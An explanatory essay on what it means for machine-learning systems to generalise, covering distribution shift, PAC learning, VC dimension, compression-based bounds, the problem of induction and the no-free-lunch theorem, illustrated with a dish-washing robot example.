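# What it means for a machine-learning system to generalise, and why the definition is disputed

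## The question and the terms it needs

In machine learning, generalisation is the ability of a trained system to handle cases that it did not meet in training. A spam filter that learned from last year's messages, for example, is useful only if it also sorts today's. Researchers have a fairly settled definition of generalisation when the new cases come from the same source as the training cases. When the new cases come from a different source, researchers use several definitions, which differ on what a system must do to count as generalising.

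In *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization* (2021), the robotics researcher Eric Jang asks in how many homes a team must collect training data before its robot can wash dishes in any home. He remarks that the textbook quantities, generalisation gap and excess risk, do not help anyone estimate that number. He sees the same question in several more formal ones: which data count as out-of-distribution, whether a model still gives correct outputs on adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered to cause errors), how a model can learn to estimate its own uncertainty, and what extrapolation is.

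### The basic vocabulary, with ten plates

One small part of the robot's job is deciding whether a plate is dirty. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the camera reports only whether a plate has visible marks. This is the input, and the correct answer, dirty or clean, is the label. Across the kitchens where the team collects data, half of the plates have marks. Of the marked plates, 90% are dirty, and of the unmarked plates, 20% are dirty, because a film of grease leaves no mark. These figures, which nobody would know in a real project, determine how often each combination of input and label occurs. This is called a probability distribution. The training examples come from the training distribution, and the cases on which someone judges or uses the system come from the test distribution.

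A hypothesis is a candidate rule from inputs to labels, and the hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner can choose from. The class here has four rules: call every plate dirty, call every plate clean, call only the marked plates dirty, or call only the unmarked plates dirty. A loss function assigns a number to each answer, here 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk of a hypothesis is its average loss over the whole distribution. "Marked means dirty" is wrong for 10% of the marked half and 20% of the unmarked half, so its risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. "Always dirty" has a risk of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45. "Always clean" has a risk of 0.55, and "unmarked means dirty" has a risk of 0.85.

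The learner has only a training set, say ten plates. Standard theory assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same fixed distribution and none depends on another. Ten photographs of a single plate would violate this assumption. Suppose an unlucky draw gives five marked plates, all dirty, and five unmarked plates, three of them dirty. The empirical risk of a hypothesis is its average loss on the sample. "Always dirty" makes two mistakes in ten and "marked means dirty" makes three, so a learner that minimises empirical risk picks "always dirty", the worse rule.

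| Quantity | Definition | Value for "always dirty" |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk | average loss on the training set | 0.20 |
| Risk | average loss over the distribution | 0.45 |
| Generalisation gap | risk minus empirical risk | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |
| Excess risk | risk minus the lowest risk in the class | 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 |

Researchers use these names loosely. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that some writers call the gap "generalization error" or even "excess risk", and Jang describes both of his terms as the difference between training and testing losses. The gap and excess risk are worth keeping separate. *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models* (2021) explains that excess risk compares a learned model with the best possible one, while the gap compares a model's results on training data with its results on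 unseen data.

A system can have a small gap and still perform badly. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the example of an untrained neural network, whose gap is small because it does about equally badly everywhere. Someone who fixed the rule "unmarked means dirty" before looking at any plates would also have a small gap, with an error of about 0.85 on both training and test plates. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) therefore says that a hypothesis generalises only if its empirical risk and its gap are both small.

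A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one rule rather than another when both fit the training data equally well, such as the design of the network or a built-in preference for simple rules. If the training set had contained only three plates, all marked and all dirty, "always dirty" and "marked means dirty" would both have fitted perfectly, but they give different predictions for every unmarked plate.

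### What a low test error covers

Since nobody can compute the risk directly, developers estimate it by measuring the average loss on a test set, a set of examples that the learner never trains on. On a thousand fresh plates, "always dirty" would have an error near 0.45, which would show that the training sample was unrepresentative.

The estimate holds for the distribution that supplied the test plates. Suppose the team films in ten homes, shuffles all the images together and holds back a fifth for testing. Every test plate then comes from a kitchen that also appears in the training set, under the same lamp and often from the same dinner service. A low error on those images is good evidence about further plates from the same ten homes. The calculation uses no data from an eleventh home, so a low test error leaves Jang's question open. *The Method of Gaps* (2024) makes the general point that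 a small difference between training and test results on some test datasets does not guarantee good results on others, although practitioners rely on this check more than on any other.

The team could hold back whole kitchens instead. *RoboCasa365* (2026), a framework for training robots in simulation, does something close to this. It uses 50 kitchen layouts modelled on real American homes for pretraining, and runs most of its evaluations in a separate set of target kitchens, where it also collects some further data. With this kind of split, each kitchen counts as one example, however many thousands of images come from it. Ten homes therefore supply only ten examples, which is a small sample from which to judge all kitchens. The score also applies only to the population that the held-out kitchens represent.

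*No Free Dessert in Machine Learning*, an essay on the newsletter Mindful Modeler, has useful names for different kinds of generalisation. Seen-to-unseen generalisation stays within one distribution. Training-to-application generalisation extends to the setting where people will use the model, which is what the dish-washing team wants. Sample-to-population generalisation extends a finding to a wider group, as when a paper claims that a model diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists do. That claim depends on whether the test images resemble the ones a radiologist sees in a normal year. All three kinds require assumptions that a test score cannot supply.

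A system that does well in one setting can fail badly in another, even when the situations are nominally the same. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same scenarios, they often misunderstood their surroundings. One of them brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the rates don't predict how often models would fail in real homes, but they do show that a good score in one setting can be weak evidence about another.

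### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the training and the test distribution. Researchers commonly sort shifts by which part of the distribution changes. The table shows how the better rule, "marked means dirty", performs in three new kitchens. Its error on the original distribution is 0.15.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
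| Covariate shift | how often each input occurs | the chance of each label, given the input | the household rinses its plates, so only 10% have marks | 0.19 |
| Label shift | how often each label occurs | how dirty plates look and how clean plates look | after a party, 90% of the plates are dirty | 0.17 |
| Concept shift | the chance of each label, given the input | how often each input occurs | the camera takes the pattern on the crockery for marks, so only 30% of "marked" plates are dirty | 0.45 |

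The errors alone don't show whether "marked means dirty" is still the best of the four rules, which matters more. Under the covariate shift it is still the best, but there are more of the plates on which it is less accurate. After the party it is no longer the best, because so many plates are dirty that even an unmarked one is dirty about 65% of the time, and "always dirty" would have an error of only 0.10. In the kitchen with patterned crockery, the best rule is "always clean", with an error of 0.25, and more data from the old kitchens, however much, would only reinforce the learner's wrong choice.

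Real kitchens mix all of these and also contain things that the training distribution never produced, such as a wooden bowl. For such inputs, the claim that "the chance of each label stays fixed" is purely an assumption, because the training data contain no examples to check it against.

### How many homes, then?

Since 2021 roboticists have measured something close to Jang's number. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a robot-control model on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same amount of data for each so that only its variety differed. They tested them in mock homes absent from the training data, where the robot had to make a bed, put laundry away, move dishes into the sink and store items in a drawer. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, it roughly matched that of a comparison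 model trained on data from the test homes.

The 104 training locations do not explain this result on their own. Without the earlier training on other tasks and other robots, training on the same locations gave much worse performance, and so did training directly on the test homes. Matching a model trained on the test home also shows only that the two models perform about equally, and both may still make mistakes such as dropping plates.

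Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) lower the number further in *HomeBody*. They connected a general-purpose model, GPT Astra, to a humanoid robot's library of skills for walking, picking up objects and opening drawers. The robot tidied a kitchen it had never seen, without training data from that environment or further learning of control. The number of homes is zero by that count, but only because the model and the skills already drew on a great deal of learning from elsewhere. Jang's question has no single answer, because the number depends on the robot, the task, everything else in the training data and the standard of success.

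### One goal under several names

Jang drew a larger conclusion from his question. He compared computer scientists to the blind men in the parable, each of whom touches a different part of an elephant and describes a different animal. Jang named six research programmes that he took to be partial descriptions of what it would take to make machines smarter:

- Causal inference looks for relations of cause and effect, which should survive when circumstances change.
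- Work on equivariance builds models whose output changes in a known way when the input does, so that a robot's planned grasp moves with the plate.
- Disentangled representations store attributes such as colour and shape separately. In Jang's example, a model that has met green grass and red apples could then make sense of red grass.
- Bayesian uncertainty spreads belief over many hypotheses, so that a system can report low confidence when they disagree.
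- Hybrid symbolic systems join learned networks to explicit rules.
- Research on explainable predictions tries to give people reasons for a model's outputs.

His own candidate for the whole elephant is the structure of language.

The observation is attractive, but Jang offers little argument for it, and it needs testing. On a strong reading, the programmes all define the same property, so a system that satisfied one definition would satisfy the rest. On a weaker reading, each programme only names some respect in which new cases may differ from old ones while the system still works. Zhilin Zhao (2026) gives a reason to doubt the strong reading in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, arguing that robustness and distribution shift raise questions that do not fit within the classical theories of approximation, optimisation and generalisation. Part of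 the disagreement is verbal, since Zhao uses "generalisation" in the classical sense of performance beyond the training sample and Jang uses it for nearly everything. But Zhao also notes that a guarantee of robustness may depend on a model of what an attacker can do, and that ordinary distribution shift implies no such model. If so, a system can be robust to attack without coping with ordinary distribution shift, or the reverse.

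### What it is, how to measure it, how to get it

Discussions of generalisation often conflate questions of definition, measurement and engineering. A dispute from September 2026 shows why this is a problem. Brett Adcock (2026), the founder of the robot maker Figure, described generalising as "doing work in unseen places" and announced that his company's humanoids had done so in 30 rented homes. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour.

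Two people from the same industry objected, as the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid systems, takes generalisation to mean that a system works in a new place and works every time. By that definition, the robots do not generalise, because they succeeded in only 237 of 420 trials. The co-founder of a rival firm, Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work equals generalisation plus reliability, which makes reliability a separate requirement. Nobody contested the count. Ensslen and Adcock disagree about what the word means, so another 420 trials with the same result would not settle their disagreement.

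Even after people agree on a definition, measuring generalisation raises problems. Figure used a strict standard, counting a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. But the robots had been trained specifically for each of the three jobs (tidying toys, folding towels and making beds), so the trials tested generalisation to new homes and new objects but not to new tasks.

How to achieve generalisation is an engineering question. In an earlier essay, *Just Ask for Generalization*, Jang argued that large amounts of diverse data matter more than clever biases in the model, which could be right under either Adcock's definition or Ensslen's. Engineering alone can't answer the dish-washing question, because someone has to decide which kitchens "any kitchen" includes and how many broken plates "works" allows.

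The same separation applies to the six programmes. Equivariance and hybrid symbolic systems are largely proposals about how to build a model. Bayesian uncertainty mostly helps a system flag cases where it may fail, and causal inference comes closest to an account of what should carry over. The programmes could therefore share a purpose and still define different things.

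## Generalising to new cases from the same distribution

For new cases from the training distribution, the accepted definition of successful learning is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The definition uses an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, both chosen in advance. A hypothesis class is PAC-learnable if some learner needs only a finite number of i.i.d. examples, whatever the distribution, to return a hypothesis whose risk is within ε of the lowest in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ, which is needed because any finite sample can be unrepresentative of the distribution.

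### How many examples a finite class needs

Suppose the dish-washing robot's camera now reports twenty yes-or-no features of each plate, such as crumbs, grease and lipstick. A rule is a list of some of these features, and a plate counts as dirty under the rule if it has at least one feature on the list. Each feature is either on the list or off it, so there are 2^20 rules, a little over a million. Suppose also that one of these rules classifies every plate correctly, and that the learner returns any rule that makes no mistakes on the training set. We can then work out how many plates the learner needs in four steps.

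1. Call a rule bad if its risk is above ε. A bad rule gets a random plate right with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The plates are independent, so a bad rule gets all m of them right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. The learner can return a bad rule only if at least one bad rule gets all m plates right. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). With |H| rules in the class, the probability of failure is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm).
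4. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is about 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.00, so m must be at least 16.86 / 0.01, or about 1,690 plates. Doubling the number of rules would add only about 69 plates. The distribution does not appear in the formula, so the team can use it without knowing how often real plates have crumbs.

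The term ln|H| is there because the learner picks its rule after seeing the data. If an engineer fixed a single rule in advance and it then made no mistakes, 300 plates would be enough. A test set is so efficient because the developer uses it to check one finished model.

Often no rule in the class is perfect. Step 2 then needs a different tool, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent bounded values is likely to stray from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class has a risk of at most

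empirical risk + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

In the earlier example of four rules and ten plates, the square root is 0.47, so the generalisation gap of 0.25 was well within the bound.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Many classes contain infinitely many rules. For example, "dirty if the grease reading is above t" is a different rule for every number t, so ln|H| is infinite and the formula is useless. But on ten plates with ten different readings, these rules can produce only eleven different sets of answers. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis built their theory on counting these sets of answers rather than the rules.

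A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, some rule in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. For the grease thresholds it is 1, because no threshold labels the less greasy of two plates dirty and the other clean. For straight lines that divide a plane it is 3. Lines can produce all eight labellings of any three points that form a triangle, but they cannot shatter any set of four points. For example, no line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two.

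Once the number of points m exceeds the VC dimension d, the number of ways a class can label them grows at most roughly like m^d, far more slowly than 2^m. With d = 3 and ten points, a class can produce at most 176 of the 1,024 possible labellings. The proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so that only the labellings of finitely many points matter and the union bound applies again.

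Anselm Blumer and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension*, derived a sample size from this. If some rule in the class is perfect, a learner that makes no mistakes on the training set succeeds whenever m is at least the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). The table compares the results for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| What the learner chooses from | Mistakes on the training set | Examples that suffice |
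|---|---|---|
| one rule, fixed in advance | none | 300 |
| 2^20 rules | none | 1,690 |
| 2^20 rules | some | 84,300, for a risk at most 0.01 above the empirical risk |
| any class with VC dimension 20 | none | 165,500 |

The list rules for plates have a VC dimension of exactly 20. If twenty plates each have one different feature, the list determines each plate's label independently. The second and fourth rows therefore both apply to this class, and their figures differ by a factor of about a hundred. Each figure is a sufficient number of examples, but the true requirement may be much lower. Later work removed the logarithm of 1/ε that multiplies d in Blumer's formula, but every learner still needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to d.

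For yes-or-no labels, a hypothesis class is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any learner and any number of examples, there is some distribution on which the learner does badly. This result is closely related to the no-free-lunch theorem.

### Networks that fit random labels

The theory suggested that neural networks might generalise because their design and training restrict them to a fairly simple class of functions, despite their many parameters. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this idea. They took two standard image collections, CIFAR10 (50,000 training images in ten classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million in a thousand classes), replaced every training label with a random one, and trained the same networks with the same settings. The table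 gives their results without regularisation, meaning without techniques such as weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) that are supposed to prevent a network from memorising.

| Images and network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small Inception | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR10, small Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
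| ImageNet, Inception v3 | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks memorised random training labels, which took only a little longer than training on the true ones. Their test accuracy was no better than guessing, because random labels contain no pattern to learn. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) lays out the argument that the networks can represent more than a simple class of functions. If they could represent only a simple class, the generalisation gap would be small for any labels. Random labels force the risk to be high, so the training error would also have to be high, but it was close to zero. A network that can fit any labelling of 50,000 images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000. For a two-class version of the task, Blumer's formula would then require about 3.8 million images just to guarantee an error below one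 half.

The experiment therefore ruled out the explanation that networks generalise because they can represent too few functions to memorise the data. It also counted against explanations based on uniform stability and regularisation. Uniform stability measures how much a learner's output can change when someone replaces one training example. It doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same for the network that generalised and the one that didn't. The CIFAR10 network reached 89.05% with its regularisers on, only a few points higher than without them, and Inception v3 fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels even with weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) in use.

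None of this contradicts the theorems. The VC bound still holds for these networks, but it is vacuous, meaning it allows an error as high as guessing would produce.

### Bounds that depend on the chosen rule

The union bound in step 3 gives every rule the same share of the failure probability δ. The shares can be unequal. Before seeing any data, someone assigns each rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and gives that rule the share δ × P(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then has a risk of at most

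empirical risk + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

Equal weights produce the earlier formula. A natural alternative gives more weight to rules with shorter descriptions, so that a rule that takes C bits to write down gets a weight of about 2^(−C). The class of rules can then be enormous, because the bound depends on the length of the chosen rule's description and not on how many other rules the network could have learned.

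For 50,000 images, the square root is about 19 if the small Inception network is stored in the usual way, at 32 bits for each of its 1.65 million parameters. The bound is then useless, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the network could be compressed to one kilobyte, the square root would be about 0.24. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes cannot be compressed that far, because the labels alone take about 166,000 bits to write down. The square root is therefore at least 1.07, and the bound is vacuous for this network, which fails to generalise.

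Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, used bounds of this kind to argue that deep learning did not require rethinking generalisation. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure by which these enormous models are simple. Wilson offers compressed length as such a measure. As evidence that these bounds can be informative, he cites one that limits the CIFAR10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

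Wilson also showed that the behaviour occurs outside neural networks. He fitted a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty on each term that grows with the term's power. The polynomial can pass through every point of pure noise, but when the data follow a simple curve, it fits a simple curve. He calls this preference for simple curves a "soft" inductive bias because it rules nothing out.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, extend the idea from a single rule to a probability distribution over rules. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with a measure of how far the distribution after training differs from the one fixed beforehand. If many slightly different networks do equally well, the description is shorter because it doesn't have to specify which one training found. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) gives a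 small example of a related saving, in which two of three equally weighted versions of a model behave identically. Naming one version contributes ln 3 to the bound, while naming the behaviour that two of them share contributes ln(3/2), which is one bit less.

Wilson's mathematical case is strong, and he agrees with Zhang and colleagues that VC dimension does not explain these results. But while a short description shows that a network will generalise, it does not explain why training found a network that has one. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, including Wilson, acknowledge this gap in their own argument in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025). The bounds are also a poor substitute for a test set. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the best bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than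 estimates from held-out data.

### Bounds for language models

Language models make the problem harder because they have billions of parameters and the words in their training text are not independent. Finzi and colleagues dealt with the dependence between words by bounding the loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. They studied the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but left out the largest because it did not compress properly. For typical values, the loss on new tokens is at most about 1.8 nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) above the training loss of about 2. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11, so the bound is much better than chance. It also gets tighter for larger models when the amount of training text grows in proportion. However, the new tokens are continuations of passages from the training set,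 so the bound does not directly cover new documents.

More recent work certifies small adjustments to an existing model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained a large adjustment, then taught its behaviour to a much smaller one. The smaller adjustment compressed on average 14,796 times further and kept 84–97% of the accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the original model and within 6–11% of the compressed model's actual accuracy.

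*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, November 2026) applied the method to models that decide whether another model's output is safe. On BeaverTails, a collection of about 300,000 labelled exchanges, the guaranteed maximum error rate was between 16.9% and 22.6%, depending on the model. The most compact adjustment to an eight-billion-parameter model takes 80 bits, about as much as ten letters of text. By the simple formula above, 80 bits add roughly 0.2 to the bound with 792 examples, the size of the paper's smallest collection, and roughly 0.01 with 300,000. Adjustments made with LoRA, the standard method, took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on BeaverTails and gave vacuous bounds even with that many examples.

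The compact versions' error rates on BeaverTails were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to accept a somewhat less accurate judge. The original model adds nothing to the description length only because the method treats it as fixed independently of the examples used for the bound. If that model had already trained on a public benchmark, a bound computed from the same benchmark would not be valid.

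Bounds that cover every parameter of a language model, rather than only an adjustment to it, exist for small models. Eamaz and Soltanalian obtained bounds of 0.60 to 0.66 bits per prediction for six four-layer models.

### A learning problem that standard mathematics leaves open

VC dimension determines whether a problem with yes-or-no labels is learnable, but no similar quantity exists for every learning problem with i.i.d. examples. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved this in *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019), which followed a preprint, *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017).

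*Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2019) retells their motivating example. A website has many advertisements, each of interest to some finite group of visitors. Its owner wants to show the advertisement whose group is most likely to include the next visitor, but knows only a sample of past visitors. In the mathematical version, each visitor is a real number between 0 and 1, every finite set of these numbers is a group, and the unknown distribution puts all its probability on a finite or endless list of numbers. The learner must return a finite set whose probability of containing the next number is close to the highest possible.

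If the visitors came from the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, this would be easy. The learner would return the set from 1 to N, where N is the highest number in its sample. It would miss the next visitor only if that visitor's number were higher than all m numbers in the sample, which by symmetry has a probability of at most 1/(m + 1).

The real numbers do not fit into such a list. How far they are from fitting depends on the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. If it is true, there is an ordering of the numbers between 0 and 1 in which the predecessors of each number do fit into a list. The learner finds the last number in its sample under this ordering and lists that number's predecessors. It then returns the number together with every entry in the list up to the furthest one that appears in the sample.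 The probability that this set misses the next visitor is at most 2/(m + 1).

Each additional infinite size between the whole numbers and the real numbers requires another stage. The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) allow so many sizes in between that no finite number of stages is enough, and in that case no learner succeeds. They also allow the continuum hypothesis, under which there are no sizes in between and a learner can succeed. ZFC therefore neither proves nor refutes that the problem is learnable.

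The result depends on two idealisations. First, the domain is infinite, whereas a computer stores numbers to a fixed precision, so its domain is finite and the learner could simply return all of it. Second, a "learner" here is any mathematical function from samples to sets, even one that relies on an ordering of the real numbers that no program could compute. Both seem to be valid objections to applying the result in practice, and the preprint acknowledges that the case may not arise there. In theory, the result still shows that no quantity like the VC dimension can characterise learnability in such a general setting.

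Learnability can also be undecidable in a sense that does not involve infinite sizes. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, separates two meanings of "undecidable": a statement may be independent of the axioms, or a question may have no algorithm that always answers it. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves the second kind for ordinary yes-or-no classification, using only computable constructions. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) likewise describes families of hypothesis classes for which no algorithm can sort the learnable from the unlearnable. These results rule out a general procedure, but one can still work out whether a particular class is learnable, as with the lines in a plane.

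### The guarantee and other distributions

Like a low test error, these guarantees apply only to the distribution that supplied the examples. With 1,690 plates, the learned rule is guaranteed, with 95% probability, to be wrong on at most 1% of plates from that distribution. If glass plates make up less than 1% of the distribution, the rule could be wrong about every glass plate and still meet the guarantee. Its error would then be 100% in a home with only glass plates.

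The same limit applies to the newest bounds. Lamb and colleagues' guarantees cover one fixed model under supervision, with one system prompt (its standing instructions) and one distribution of user requests, and changing any of these can require a new calculation. Zhu and colleagues' bounds apply to a new domain only if someone supplies labelled examples from it. If the model was chosen without looking at those examples, the description length drops out of the formula, and the method reduces to testing the model on an ordinary test set from the new domain. Bounds that relate two different distributions need further assumptions about how they are connected.

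## Why the data never settle how to go on

Every guarantee for new cases from the same distribution depends on the assumption that future cases will resemble those already seen. In 1739 the philosopher David Hume concluded that no argument could justify such an assumption.

### Hume, Goodman and Kripke

Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs the argument with Hume's example of bread. Every loaf a person has eaten has nourished them, so they expect the next one to do the same. Hume thought this inference relies on a principle of uniformity, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. He saw only two ways to argue for the principle. Pure reasoning cannot prove it, because supposing that the next loaf will be poisonous involves no contradiction. Experience cannot support it either, since inferring that nature will stay uniform from its past uniformity already assumes the principle.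 Hume thought people make such inferences out of habit.

Asking only for a probable conclusion, as one reply suggests, still requires a version of Hume's principle. PAC learning proves that a learned rule is probably approximately correct, but the proof assumes that the data are i.i.d., and therefore that tomorrow's plates come from the same distribution as today's.

Nelson Goodman showed in 1946 that a problem remains even if we accept that nature is uniform. Suppose a thing is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. All the observations that support "emeralds are green" support "emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two hypotheses disagree about every emerald from 2030 onwards. Both extend a past regularity into the future, so assuming that nature is uniform does not favour either.

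Goodman argued that we cannot reject grue as needlessly complicated, because which terms are complicated depends on the language. Our definition of "grue" mentions a date, but people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words could define "green" only as "grue until 1 January 2030 and bleen afterwards". His own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. That explains which word people will go on using, but it gives no reason to expect predictions made with that word to be right. It is also little help with an untrained neural network, which has made no past predictions.

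Saul Kripke's version, from his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, concerns the rules that people follow. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All their earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125, but doubts whether anything in the person's past use of the word made it refer to addition. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply this argument to language models, which also have only a finite record of use to learn from.

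### A red pixel in the corner

The underdetermination that worried Goodman arises easily in machine learning. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a neural network that learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. By coincidence, the top-left pixel is red in every training image. The rules "cat" and "cat XOR pixel colour" then both fit the training data perfectly. The second rule, in which XOR means "exclusive or", gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the wrong answer when it is yellow.

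| Image | Corner pixel | Answer under "cat" | Answer under "cat XOR pixel colour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | red | cat | cat |
| dog | red | dog | dog |
| cat | yellow | cat | dog |
| dog | yellow | dog | cat |

Both rules have zero risk on the training distribution, so both meet the PAC guarantee however small ε is. A million more training images would not separate them, and neither would a test set from the same source. On images with a yellow corner, the first rule is always right and the second is always wrong. A single labelled image with a yellow corner would eliminate the second rule, but it would leave similar rules that depend on another pixel, or on a colour that has not yet appeared in the corner.

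As Aaronson and his co-authors point out, nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail in this way. A network can also represent the two rules almost equally easily. If it reliably learns "cat", the explanation must therefore be its inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some of the rules that fit the data rather than others.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from the 1990s, describes what happens when nobody assumes anything about which rules are likely. Suppose the dish-washing robot has to learn which of five kinds of dish can go in a dishwasher. In its training data, china, glass and steel are all labelled dishwasher-safe, and there are no examples of wood or cast iron. All four ways of labelling those two are consistent with the data. The table gives the error on the two unseen kinds for three learners.

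| Correct labels for wood and cast iron | Learner that predicts "yes, yes" | Learner that predicts "no, no" | Learner that predicts "yes, no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| yes, no | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| no, yes | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| no, no | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The fourth possible learner, which predicts "no, yes", also averages 50%. Whatever a learner predicts, it gets both dishes right under one labelling, both wrong under another, and one right under each of the remaining two. The same holds for each of the eight ways of labelling the three dishes in the training data, so the average over all 32 labellings of the five dishes is also 50%. In reality, wood and cast iron should both stay out of the dishwasher, so the learner that continued the pattern would get both wrong and the one that reversed it would get both right.

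Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the general result for any finite set of possible inputs and any number of training examples smaller than that set. If every learning situation has equal weight, every learner has an expected error of one half on the inputs it has not seen. This also holds when the same input can have different labels on different occasions. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. He applied this even to cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the training data and choosing the learner that predicts it better. On his account, cross-validation has no more formal justification than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the learner that predicts it worse.

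The theorem is consistent with the PAC guarantee, under which 1,690 plates were enough for the robot to learn which of twenty features make a plate dirty. That guarantee assumed that one of about a million list rules was correct. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 kinds of plate, which can be labelled in 2^1,048,576 ways. If any of these labellings could be correct, the hypothesis class has a VC dimension of 1,048,576, and the number of examples required grows to match. After 1,690 plates, more than a million kinds would still be unseen, and every combination of labels for them would still be possible. Wolpert also counts only errors on unseen inputs, while PAC risk includes inputs that appeared in training.

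### What the uniform average assumes

Giving every labelling equal weight is itself a strong assumption, because it makes the label of each unseen dish independent of the training data. However many dishes turn out to be safe, the chance that the next kind is safe remains 50%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an early critique by Rao and colleagues (1995), who called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". On this reading, the theorem shows only that all learners do equally badly when the training data carry no information about unseen cases.

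Wolpert responded that anyone who replaces the uniform weighting must justify the replacement, since as many weightings favour learner A over learner B as the reverse. He put the burden of proof on the user of an algorithm, who has to show that the real world is one of the worlds that suit it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that counting weightings equally only repeats the assumption of uniformity at a higher level. They also question whether it makes sense to speak of the probability that the universe will produce one learning situation rather than another. Wolpert treats this probability as something like a physical chance. They see no reason to believe that such a chance exists, or that it is uniform if it does, so they place the burden of proof on him.

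This seems right, but a weaker claim holds without any averaging. For every learner that takes only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. In the table, if the correct labels are "no, no", the learner that predicts "yes, yes" gets both dishes wrong, while the one that predicts "no, no" gets both right. So no method can succeed from the data alone in every situation where success is possible.

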